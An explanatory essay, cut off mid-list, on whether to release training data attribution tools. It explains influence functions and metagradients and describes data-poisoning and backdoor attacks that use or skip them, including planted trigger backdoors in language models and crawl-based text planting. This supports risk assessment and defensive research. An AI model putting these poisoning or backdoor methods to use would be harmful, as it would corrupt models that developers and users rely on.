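# Releasing training data attribution tools: weighing their use in audits against their use in data poisoning

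## What training data attribution measures and who wants the answers

Training data attribution estimates how a machine-learning model's behaviour would change if someone removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. A language model learns from billions of passages of text, but its parameters keep no readable record of what it learned from each one. Attribution methods try to recover that link after training by giving a training example a numerical influence score for one behaviour of the model, such as its answer to a particular question.

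People want these scores for opposed reasons. A safety researcher who catches a model giving dangerous advice wants to find the training data behind it. A novelist may want to know whether their books influenced a model's prose. Someone who wants to corrupt a model wants to know which examples to plant. The same calculation serves all of them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, already used it both to find errors in datasets and to build training images that looked unaltered but flipped a neural network's predictions. Anyone who develops a better attribution method therefore has to decide how much of it to release, and to whom. That decision depends first on what the scores measure and how reliable they are.

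### The influence formula

Koh and Liang framed attribution as a counterfactual question: what would the model do if this example had not been in the training data? The direct way to find out is to delete the example, train again and compare. For a million examples that means a million extra training runs. An influence function is a formula that avoids them by estimating, from the model already at hand, the effect of slightly reweighting one example. For a training example $z$ and a query $q$ (the input whose output is under study), the score is

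$$\text{influence}(z,q) \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta f(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters and $L$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The quantity measured on the query is $f$, which is often also a loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

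The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions that the rest of the data constrain less. The query gradient, $\nabla_\theta f(q,\hat\theta)$, converts the parameter change into a change in the output. The product of the three is the score, which gives the effect per unit of extra weight on $z$. Deleting one of $n$ examples removes its weight of $1/n$ from the average loss, so the predicted effect of the deletion is the score times $-1/n$.

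A one-parameter model fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates this. The parameter $\theta$ minimises the average of half the squared distances to the data, so it equals their mean, 4. The output under study is $\theta$ itself, so the query gradient is 1, and the Hessian is also 1. The training gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence score is therefore 6, and deleting the 10 should change the mean by 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5. Actual deletion leaves 1, 2 and 3, so the mean falls to 2, a drop of 2.

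The formula misses a quarter of the effect because it holds the Hessian fixed, as if the mean were still taken over four numbers when only three remain. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this by dividing the estimate by $1-h$, where the leverage $h$ is roughly the share of the curvature that comes from the example. Here $h$ is 1/4, and 1.5 divided by 3/4 gives exactly 2. In their tests with logistic regression on image, text and audio data, the plain formula typically underestimated the true effect, while the rescaled one came close to it. The underestimate is worst when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more.

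An underestimate would do little harm if it shrank every score by the same proportion, because the ranking would stay the same. This happens with the four numbers, where the estimated effect of each single deletion is three quarters of its true size. Real examples differ in leverage, so the ranking can also be wrong. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a linear regression in which the influence function ranks one point first, but deleting a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most. The derivation also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a training run that reached its minimum, and deep learning satisfies neither condition.

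### Checking scores against retraining

So the scores need checking against real retraining, and checking them one example at a time seldom works. Two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary, and this noise can hide the effect of a single example. *RL-IF* (2026) reports this problem for online reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show that the noise also affects the scores themselves. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One image got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

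Researchers get round the noise by removing many examples at once. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrains the model on each. For every subset the tester also adds up the influence scores of the examples in it, which gives the method's prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes:

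$$\text{LDS}(q)=\text{Spearman}\Big(\sum_{z\in S_m}\text{score}(z,q),\;\; F_q(S_m)\Big)\quad\text{over subsets } S_1,\dots,S_M$$

where $F_q(S_m)$ is the average output on the query after retraining on subset $S_m$. Testers then average over queries. A score of 1 means the method put every subset in the right order, and 0 means its predictions had no relation to the outcomes. The test is expensive. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used 50 subsets, each half the training set, but *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) puts the usual requirement for checks of this kind at hundreds or even thousands of retrainings. Nobody does that for a frontier language model, so evidence about accuracy comes from small models.

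LDS measures whether predicted effects are in the right order and ignores their size, so a high score means less than it may seem to. In the four-number example, deleting both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the formula's two estimates add up to 1.25. The estimates for every other pair are off by the same factor of two, so the LDS over pairs is a perfect 1. That error would matter for a royalty scheme that paid in proportion to predicted effects, but not for a researcher looking for the most harmful examples. Adding up individual scores also misses joint effects, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. If a dataset holds two copies of a document, deleting either one alone may change nothing, while deleting both changes a great deal.

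Retraining noise, by contrast, makes good methods look worse. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that it multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset and $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to the variance caused by the data. They derive this for the ordinary Pearson correlation, but the rank version behaves much the same. For a common image-classification set-up they estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43, which means a flawless method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and about 0.77 with five. For the small language model GPT-2 they estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39, which lowers scores far less. An LDS is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same set-up.

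### Four families of methods

Retraining on subsets is the most faithful approach because it observes the counterfactual directly. Computing exact Shapley values, which divide credit by a rule from game theory, would require a training run for every possible subset of the data. Practical versions sample subsets and fit a regression, but one well-known version still involved training over 100,000 networks, according to *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024). *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) is a recent method that builds on this approach but avoids most of the retraining. It keeps the model frozen and trains small add-ons to the model's internal activations, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset. It then solves for the few examples that best explain the add-ons' effects on a query. On language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters,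 STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods compared for pretraining data and ran more than twelve times as fast as the strongest competing methods.

Similarity methods, which need relatively little compute, rank training examples by how closely they resemble the query in shared words, in the output of a separate text-embedding model or in the model's own hidden states. Measuring word overlap requires no access to the model. But an example can resemble the query without having much effect on the model's output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models and found negligible rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When the two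 methods drew on different kinds of information, accuracy was mostly below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A list of similar documents is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but weak evidence that those documents influenced the output.

Influence functions at one checkpoint apply the formula above to a single saved copy of the model. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to write down, so methods in this family differ mainly in how they approximate it. EK-FAC uses a structured approximation and can keep gradients at full size, while TrackStar compresses them. Cheng and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient for every training example takes slightly more compute than pretraining did. The developer can do this once, though, and save the results in a gradient store, an index of compressed gradients that makes later queries fast. Cheng and colleagues estimate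 that a store for 60 billion training sequences, with about 16,000 numbers kept for each, would take up roughly a petabyte, which a large lab can afford.

The fourth family differentiates through training. It works backward through every update of the training run to compute a metagradient, the derivative of the final model's behaviour with respect to the weight of each training example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the exact computation practical. In tests that dropped random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's predictions reached an LDS of 0.97, while the older methods tested did no better than guessing. Its accuracy falls as more data is dropped, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset.

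Most attribution methods predict how a freshly trained model would behave on average. With MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters and the data order to predict how one particular model would have turned out. Investigators often want this kind of prediction for a system already in use, but it requires someone to have kept enough of the original run to reproduce it.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in their open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, scored 50 queries and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models.

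| Method | Family | LDS | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact differentiation through training | 0.98 | About 3–5 training runs per query | Training data and a reproducible run with saved intermediate states |
| SOURCE | Approximate differentiation through training | 0.39 | A Hessian approximation at each of a few checkpoints | Training data and those checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at one checkpoint | 0.26 | A gradient for every training example, plus a large Hessian approximation | Training data and final parameters |
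| TrackStar | Influence function at one checkpoint | 0.18 | A gradient for every training example, compressed and reusable | Training data and final parameters |

The gap between the first row and the rest is too wide to be noise, but the exact figures depend on the set-up. Vary and colleagues got 0.46 from EK-FAC on the same kind of model and text by averaging its scores over ten trained models and testing on half-size subsets. The ranking also may not hold for practical tasks. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts to their sources, and found that no method was best across all three and that simpler baselines sometimes did about as well.

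Computing time depends heavily on the number of queries. For a single query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one processor, and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long. But MAGIC needs another backward pass through training for each new query, while the computation for a gradient store is spread over thousands of queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, narrow that difference by sending well-chosen combinations of queries through each backward pass and estimating the individual scores from the results.

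Access to checkpoints may matter more than cost. Quirke and colleagues point out that the makers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint, so MAGIC and SOURCE can't be applied to the original training. But anyone who fine-tunes such a model has every checkpoint from the fine-tuning run. The most accurate method is therefore available to people who train a model themselves, but not to most people who want to investigate someone else's.

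### Poisoning, backdoors, proxies and membership

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker needs only a way to influence the data, such as a web page that a developer's crawler will collect, and doesn't need access to the model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

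A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Not all poisoning plants a backdoor. Panda and colleagues looked for poisoned examples that shifted the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and found that their scores could reliably identify these examples.

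A proxy model is a model that someone trains or downloads to stand in for one whose internals they cannot access. They compute influence scores on the proxy and hope the scores carry over to the target. Auditors may do this when a developer refuses them access, and attackers may do it too. The proxy does not always have to be good, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports one test in which even untrained models gave scores that beat a random ranking.

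Membership inference is narrower than attribution because it tests only whether a given item was in the training data. An item can be present and have almost no effect. Panda and colleagues connect the two by defining an example's influence as how well an observer could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. A tool that measures either influence or membership well may therefore reveal something about the other, which matters if the training data include private records.

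### Who wants the scores, and what there is to release

A model's developer has its training data, checkpoints and parameters, and can run any of these methods. Cheng and colleagues list benefits for developers, including fewer false claims and better data selection. They expected most developers to keep the tools to themselves, because opening the training data would give away their curation work, expose them to lawsuits and perhaps breach privacy agreements. Safety researchers want to trace harmful behaviour to its source. Those inside a lab have the same access as the developer, while those outside work mostly on open models.

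An outside auditor wants to check a developer's account of a model and depends on whatever access the developer or a regulator grants. A copyright claimant wants evidence that particular works shaped a model's output, but the opposing party controls nearly all of that evidence. Some proposals would pay data providers royalties based on their attribution scores, which gives providers a reason to raise those scores. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. Claimants and developers both have an incentive to do this, and the low agreement Schoenegger and Roth measured between methods gives them ample opportunity.

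The attacker wants scores for data that are not yet in the training set, to choose what to plant. The release decision depends on how much more people, including the attacker, can do with the tool than without it. If cruder methods already poison a model well, a precise attribution tool may add little for the attacker.

A developer of attribution methods can separately release a paper, code, a gradient store or a query service. A paper explains the method, and a skilled reader can rebuild it with effort. Code removes most of that effort but may come much later. MAGIC appeared as a paper in April 2025, and the first open-source implementation came with Bergson in June 2026. A gradient store is specific to one model and one dataset. It lets its holder skip the step that takes the most compute, but releasing it is a more serious disclosure than publishing code because it contains a compressed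 trace of every training example. With a query service, the operator keeps the data, the model and the store, returns only answers, and can limit what those answers contain. Cheng and colleagues suggest allowing queries on selected examples only, or naming the source of an influential passage without showing the passage.

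## Establish what an attacker could do with the method

A poisoning attack can use the same derivative as an attribution score, which relates a change in the training data to a change in the trained model. An investigator uses it to find which examples in the existing data mattered to some output, while an attacker uses it to find how to change the data to get the output they want. How much a method could help an attacker therefore depends on how accurately its derivative predicts the effects of deliberate changes, whereas researchers usually test attribution scores on random deletions.

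### From scoring an example to editing it

The influence formula gives the effect of adding a little weight to one training example. Replacing an example $z$ with an edited version moves a weight of $1/n$ from the old version to the new one, so the predicted effect is the difference between their two influence scores, divided by $n$. Koh and Liang derived this, and for a small edit $\delta$ they reduced it to a single expression:

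$$\Delta f \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

Only the term in brackets is new. It describes how the training example's gradient changes as the example's content changes, pixel by pixel in the case of an image. The query gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same as in the attribution score, and the inverse Hessian is the hard part to compute for a large model. Anyone who has built a good attribution tool of this kind has already done most of the work needed to compute edits to training examples.

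The four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show the reversal. Their mean is 4. Suppose an attacker wants to raise it to 5. The query gradient and the Hessian are both 1, as before. The training gradient is $\theta - z$, so the bracket is −1, and the formula predicts that adding $\delta$ to one number moves the mean by $\delta/4$. The attacker therefore needs to add 4, for example by changing the 10 to 14, which makes the total 20 and the mean exactly 5. The formula underestimated the effect of a deletion by a quarter, but it is exact here because there are still four numbers after the edit.

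The attacker could equally well have changed the 3 to 7, even though the two numbers have very different influence scores, 6 for the 10 and −1 for the 3. An attacker can't work out what to edit, or how, from a ranked list of influential examples alone. For that they need the derivative with respect to an example's content, which a tool may or may not provide.

### Koh and Liang's altered photographs

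For their attack, Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of an existing image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs. The model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of those 591, they looked for a change to a single training photograph, too slight for a person to see, that would make the model misclassify the test photograph once retrained. They found one for 335 (57%). They succeeded for 77% by altering two training photographs, and for all but one by altering ten.

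Each of those attacks targeted one test photograph and used its own altered training set. Koh and Liang also targeted 30 pictures of Koh's dog at once, and altering one training photograph flipped the prediction on 16 of them.

The conditions favoured the attack. Retraining only the last layer turns the problem into logistic regression, where the influence formula works well, and 1,800 examples is a small enough training set for one photograph to have a noticeable effect. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew. They also found that an edit too small to see in the pixels shifted the features the network computed from the image by about the usual distance between an image and the centre of its class. A defender who examined those features might notice the edit.

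The attack also did not depend on the invention of an attribution method. Koh and Liang point out that it is mathematically equivalent to one that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 against support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Biggio and colleagues derived the same gradient from the conditions that a fully trained model satisfies, without mentioning influence. Koh and Liang's contribution was to make the calculation practical for a neural network and to hide the edits, which had been obvious in the earlier attack. They also suggested that developers could use the same gradient defensively, to measure how vulnerable a model is to altered data.

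### Infusion

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to more data and eventually to text, using a modern approximation to the Hessian. They assume that the attacker can inspect the architecture and parameters of a proxy model and has a representative sample of the training data. The attacker can edit 100 to 200 of the target's training documents, but cannot control document order or any later training.

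Infusion first uses EK-FAC, one of the single-checkpoint methods, to find the training examples with the most useful influence on the desired output. It then computes edits to those examples, and the researchers put the edited versions back in the training set and retrain the model. This assumes a lot of access, because the method picks the best 100 examples from the whole training set, while a real attacker can usually edit only the part they control, such as their own web pages.

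The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a small network for ten passes over 45,000 images. They then ran 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test images with each of the ten classes as the target. In each trial they edited 100 training images, returned to the model as it was after nine passes, and reran the last pass on the edited data. The probability of the target class rose in every trial. The model ranked the target class first in 37% of trials, up from 10%.

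The success rate started at 10% because each image was tested with every class as its target, including the one the model already predicted. As a result, 200 of the 2,000 trials counted as successes before the attack began. Even if all 200 remained successes, the attack produced 547 new ones in the other 1,800 trials, a rate of about 30%. That is a substantial effect from editing 0.2% of the images, but in most trials the attack moved the probabilities without changing the model's answer.

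Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so much of the effect came from using the derivative. The upper benchmark was a cruder attack that replaced 100 training images with copies of the test image under the wrong label. Infusion matched it only in some trials.

Rosser and colleagues then tested whether edits computed on one kind of network would affect another. They used two small image networks of different design and ran 300 trials, covering every pair of true class and target class. The edits carried over in both directions, but weakly and unevenly. For some pairs, they raised the probability of the target class by 0.2 to 0.5, while random noise raised it by at most 0.1. These figures overstate the typical effect because the published comparison shows the best result for each pair, not the average. Both networks were also trained on the same images, so the test does not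 cover an attacker whose data only resemble the target network's.

#### Why the effect weakened on text

For text, the researchers first trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Caesar ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The attack tried to make the model apply a different shift from the one in its instructions. In the example the paper examines most closely, the target shift gained more probability than any other wrong shift, but the model still rated the right shift far more likely. When a model has learned a task with near certainty, a small change in probability is unlikely to change its answer.

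The attack had partial success with a 26-letter alphabet, where it worked better when the instructed and target shifts differed by an amount that shares a factor with 26. It did uniformly worse with a 29-letter alphabet, where no difference shares a factor with 29 because 29 is prime. Transformers often learn this kind of arithmetic as a set of repeating waves, and the researchers suggest that the edits worked where those waves already represented two shifts similarly. They conclude that Infusion mostly amplifies tendencies a model already has. It may therefore be better suited to bringing out an existing bias than to planting a wholly new behaviour.

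The cipher test also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The researchers altered the numerical vectors that represent letters inside the model, which an attacker couldn't do by publishing text on a web page. In their last experiment, they therefore edited words instead. They trained a language model with about 8 million parameters on 2.1 million simple children's stories, then tried to make it favour one animal's name where it would normally use another's. To do this, they replaced about a tenth of each of 100 stories and repeated the final stretch of training.

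The chosen animal gained more probability than animals that were not the target, so the edits did have a specific effect. But it overtook the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. Rosser and colleagues give several reasons:

- The model was larger, and the influence estimates were less accurate.
- A hundred stories are a far smaller share of 2.1 million than 100 images are of 45,000.
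- Words are discrete. The method has to compute a smooth blend of possible words and then round it to real ones, and the rounding loses part of the calculated effect.

The experiment changed all of these factors at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Dilution may matter less than it appears from the totals, because the edited share was nearly the same in the stretch of training that the researchers repeated (0.16% for the stories and 0.22% for the images). This makes the poorer estimates and the rounding more likely explanations, although the language model had also seen far more unedited data beforehand.

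In both settings the researchers repeated only the end of training, and the effect shrank when they retrained for longer. They say there is no good evidence that the present attacks would survive full pretraining or the fine-tuning that follows it. Infusion's results on text are therefore weak evidence of danger, but they are also weak evidence of safety, because attribution researchers are working to produce better influence estimates, which would remove one of the causes of failure.

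### Differentiating through the whole training run

Metagradients supply such estimates, because they follow the actual training run instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Write $s_t$ for the state of training after $t$ updates, meaning the parameters and whatever else the optimiser keeps. Write $c$ for anything someone could have chosen differently at the start. Each update turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,c)$, and the chain rule gives

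$$\frac{d f}{d c} \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,c)}{\partial c}$$

The first factor in each term is the effect of one update's result on the final output, through all later updates. The second is the direct effect of the choice on that update.

In the example of the four numbers, suppose that training starts from 0 and each update moves the parameter halfway to the mean of the data. Two updates take it to 2 and then to 3, and training stops there, short of the minimum at 4. Raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the mean by 1/4. The first update then ends 1/8 higher, and the second update halves that difference to 1/16. The second update also moves halfway to the higher mean, which adds another 1/8. The metagradient is the sum, 3/16. The influence formula gives 1/4, the change if training had run to the minimum. An attacker who relied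 on it would raise one number by 4 and expect the parameter to rise by 1, but it would rise by only 3/4.

The obstacle is memory, because the calculation works backward from the last update, while training produces the states in forward order. Differentiating directly means storing every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a toy model that recognizes handwritten digits. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the state at a few points in the run and recreates the others as needed by rerunning training from the nearest saved point. This works only if the rerun is identical to the original run.

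REPLAY divides the training run into segments, then divides each segment again, until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. Using more segments at each division takes more memory but less computing time. For a run of 1,024 updates, dividing by 2 each time means storing roughly 20 states and running training about 11 times. Dividing by 32 means storing roughly 64 states and running it about 3 times. Saving every state would mean storing more than 1,000. The researchers computed metagradients this way for models with up to two billion parameters.

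When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training code, the exact derivatives it computed were often infinite. Small changes in the data had erratic effects on the final model, so the derivatives were of little use for predicting those effects. The researchers looked for changes to network design and training that would make the model respond more smoothly, and found some that reduced accuracy only slightly. The need for smoothness also limits attribution. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary updates before the analysed part of the run are usually enough to make it smooth, but an investigator who does this can't attribute anything to the data used in those early updates.

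### The same machinery for attribution and for poisoning

The use of a metagradient depends on what $c$ represents. If $c$ is the list of weights on the training examples, the metagradient is a set of influence scores. MAGIC starts with the model's actual output and adds, for each example, its score times the change in its weight. If $c$ is the content of some training images, the metagradient shows how to alter them. Engstrom and colleagues published the poisoning attack a month before MAGIC appeared.

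The attack aimed to lower a model's accuracy on all images, which is harder than making it misclassify one test image. The researchers could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), including their labels. They repeatedly computed the metagradient, adjusted the images and trained again. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a one-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same test. Its developers had reported a larger drop, but they had not required the poisoned data to be valid images, so the comparison applies to this stricter version of the task.

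This result is more worrying than Infusion's for two reasons. The researchers measured accuracy on models trained from a new random start with the data in a new order, so the effect did not depend on one particular run. The attack also worked on training code that the attacker had not adapted. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6% when the researchers used the same poisoned images in an ordinary, unsmoothed version of the training process. However, the attacker in this test knew all the training data and nearly all the details of training, could alter more than ten times the share of the data that Infusion did, and did not need to hide the changes. A developer would also probably notice a 14-point drop in accuracy in routine testing.

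Chen and colleagues used MAGIC to test the same derivative for attribution. MAGIC's LDS was above 0.99 on a language model with 92 million parameters, with either 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data removed. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%. That decline matters less to an attacker than to an investigator who wants to predict the effect of a large deletion, because the attacker can take a small step, compute a new metagradient and continue. A high LDS for small changes is therefore a warning that the method could help an attacker, even if it predicts the effects of large changes poorly. A high score does not prove that an attack would work, because the LDS tests random deletions and an attacker makes carefully chosen edits.

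The amount of computation needed also differs between auditors and attackers. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, so an auditor who wants to explain 500 outputs needs 500 passes. An attacker can usually express their goal as one number, such as the average error over thousands of images, which takes only one pass per attack step. When Chen and colleagues combined 500 queries into 50 passes, their better method reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the language model, well under half of the full calculation's scores. An auditor with many queries may therefore have to accept much less accurate scores than an attacker with a single goal.

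### Rewarding a text generator with attribution scores

Infusion lost much of its effect when it converted its continuous edits into words. The Dataset Policy Gradient, the method in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), avoids that step by having a language model write complete new texts. It then uses attribution to give the model feedback on which texts helped.

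The generator writes a batch of texts, and a second model, the target, trains on them. A metagradient then scores each text by how much giving it extra weight in training would have moved the target towards the chosen goal. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, making the generator more likely to write texts like those that scored well. The target then starts afresh, and the cycle repeats. Without attribution, each round of training would produce only one result for the whole batch, without showing which texts were responsible. The goal can be any measure that changes smoothly with the target's parameters.

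To test how fine the control could be, the researchers tried to make the changes in a 21-by-21 square of weights in GPT-2's output layer form a QR code, with each cell black or white depending on whether its weight rose or fell during training. The generator, a small Llama model, was only tasked with rephrasing Wikipedia articles. After 200 rounds, ordinary training on its rephrasings produced a code that a phone could scan.

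That means the researchers could control, through text alone, the direction in which about 441 chosen weights changed in a layer that contains millions. A random pattern would almost never scan, so one success shows that such control is possible. But the researchers ran the experiment only once, because each round used about 98,000 texts, and one run isn't enough to establish how reliable the method is. QR codes also tolerate some errors, so a readable code doesn't prove that every cell was right. In a smaller version with 42 weights, the first run came close to the intended picture, and a second, with different articles, matched it perfectly.

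The smaller version also let the researchers test which parts of the method were necessary. The best results came from metagradients that followed all 96 updates of the target's training and accounted for Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models. Versions that used a simpler optimiser failed, even in a test where the final training used Adam. With a single update, the simpler version just compares the gradient of the goal with the gradient of each text, a common way to approximate influence with little compute. In this experiment, at least, only the accurate scores could steer the generator. This is the most direct evidence that progress in attribution could also give an attacker finer control.

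In two other experiments, the goals were easier to see in the text. The generator began to write its rephrasings in German, Spanish, French or Italian when the goal was based on the target's performance in that language, though its instructions never mentioned translation. When the goal was based on a random 32-character string, the generator learned to produce that exact string, which had never appeared in its earlier output. Simple alternatives failed at both, except in rare cases where they repeated a few words over and over.

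Thrush and colleagues warn that others could use the method for subtle poisoning, but none of their experiments was an attack. They trained a pattern into the target's weights and did not try to make the model behave harmfully. They also knew the target's starting parameters and how it would train, and the generator produced all the text used in the target's additional training. Someone who supplies a synthetic dataset for fine-tuning a popular open model might have most of these advantages, while someone who plants pages for a web crawler has none.

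### Questions to ask about a new method

A reviewer can use these experiments to judge a method that no one has yet tried to misuse. The reviewer can tell the stronger results from the weaker ones by asking four questions.

| Study | What it changed | Proxy to target | Real text | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Existing images | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rosser and colleagues | Existing images and stories | Weak, between two small image networks | Answers flipped at about 0.1% of positions | Effect shrank with longer retraining |
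| Engstrom and colleagues | Existing images and labels | 10-point drop after moving to ordinary training code | Not tested | Survived full training from scratch |
| Thrush and colleagues | Wrote new texts | Some success on a close relative of the target | Worked for several goals | Not tested on other data |

Most gradient-based methods need only one more derivative to score edits as well as examples, and a reviewer should assume that someone will add it. Scoring only whole examples does not make a method safe, because the Dataset Policy Gradient needs only scores for whole texts, provided that they are accurate and that attackers can get them for their own texts. A tool that can score only documents already in the training set is considerably less useful to an attacker.

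The right test of whether the method works from a proxy computes the changes on one model, measures their effect on another with a different design and different data, and reports the average result as well as the best. No study in the table does all of this. How well a proxy works also depends on the target. An attacker who wants to affect a secret model must hope that the proxy resembles it, but if someone else will fine-tune the target from public parameters, the attacker can download an almost perfect proxy.

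To judge whether the method works on discrete text, a reviewer should look for a test that uses real words and counts changed answers. Results for images, or from altering a model's internal vectors, do not show whether it does. Counting answers matters because in Infusion's story experiment, the probabilities moved in the intended direction in most trials while the answers hardly changed.

A convincing test of whether the effect lasts through further training would train the target from a new random start on the altered data, then continue training on clean data, as a developer would when turning a raw language model into an assistant. The metagradient attack passed the first half of that test for images. None of these studies shows an attribution-guided attack on a language model that passes both halves.

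## Compare the attacker's gain with poisoning that uses no attribution

Attribution can guide a poisoning attack, but many attacks work without it. A decision to release an attribution tool therefore depends on how much more an attacker can do with the tool than without it. If an attack succeeds on 60% of inputs with the tool and 55% without it, keeping the tool secret lowers the success rate by only five percentage points.

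Policymakers have used a similar standard. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its description of dangerous AI capabilities from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. One of the order's examples was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that only repeated what non-experts could easily find elsewhere would not fit that example.

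The comparison is fair only if the attacker has the same resources with and without the tool:

$$\text{added gain}(k,B)\;=\;A_{\text{with}}(k,B)\;-\;A_{\text{without}}(k,B)$$

$k$ is the number of poisoned examples the attacker can plant. $B$ is the number of trial runs. In each run, the attacker trains a model on one candidate set of poisoned examples and measures the result. $A$ is the highest attack success rate the attacker can reach with $k$ examples and $B$ runs. The same tool can be valuable to the attacker at one value of $B$ and nearly worthless at another.

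Published studies of poisoning attacks often report only part of this. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "efficiency" to mean how an attack's success relates to the amount of poisoned data, which covers $k$ but not $B$. They also point out that many studies assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model. An attacker who lacks that knowledge can't run realistic trials.

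### Planting documents without choosing them

Poisoning without attribution is already a worrying threat to large language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to find out how many planted documents create a backdoor. The backdoor only had to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers generated the planted documents at random, scattered them through the training data and did not try to find the most effective ones. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

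Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In these experiments, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and the attack worked about equally well on both. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

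An attribution tool might reduce the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to, say, 50. That would matter little to someone who can publish web pages in bulk, but more to a contractor who can slip only a few examples into a fine-tuning dataset that a colleague may read.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The evidence for unguided attacks therefore has the same gap as the evidence for attribution-guided ones, so the gap is no reason to think that attribution adds more. In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues defend publication partly on the grounds that it gives attackers little extra help, because the attacks they ran were already in the literature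 and they released no code or data that would make them easier.

### Getting text into the training data

An attacker who targets pretraining must first get text into the dataset at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments planted on web pages that other people own. They multiplied three measured rates:

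- They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining.
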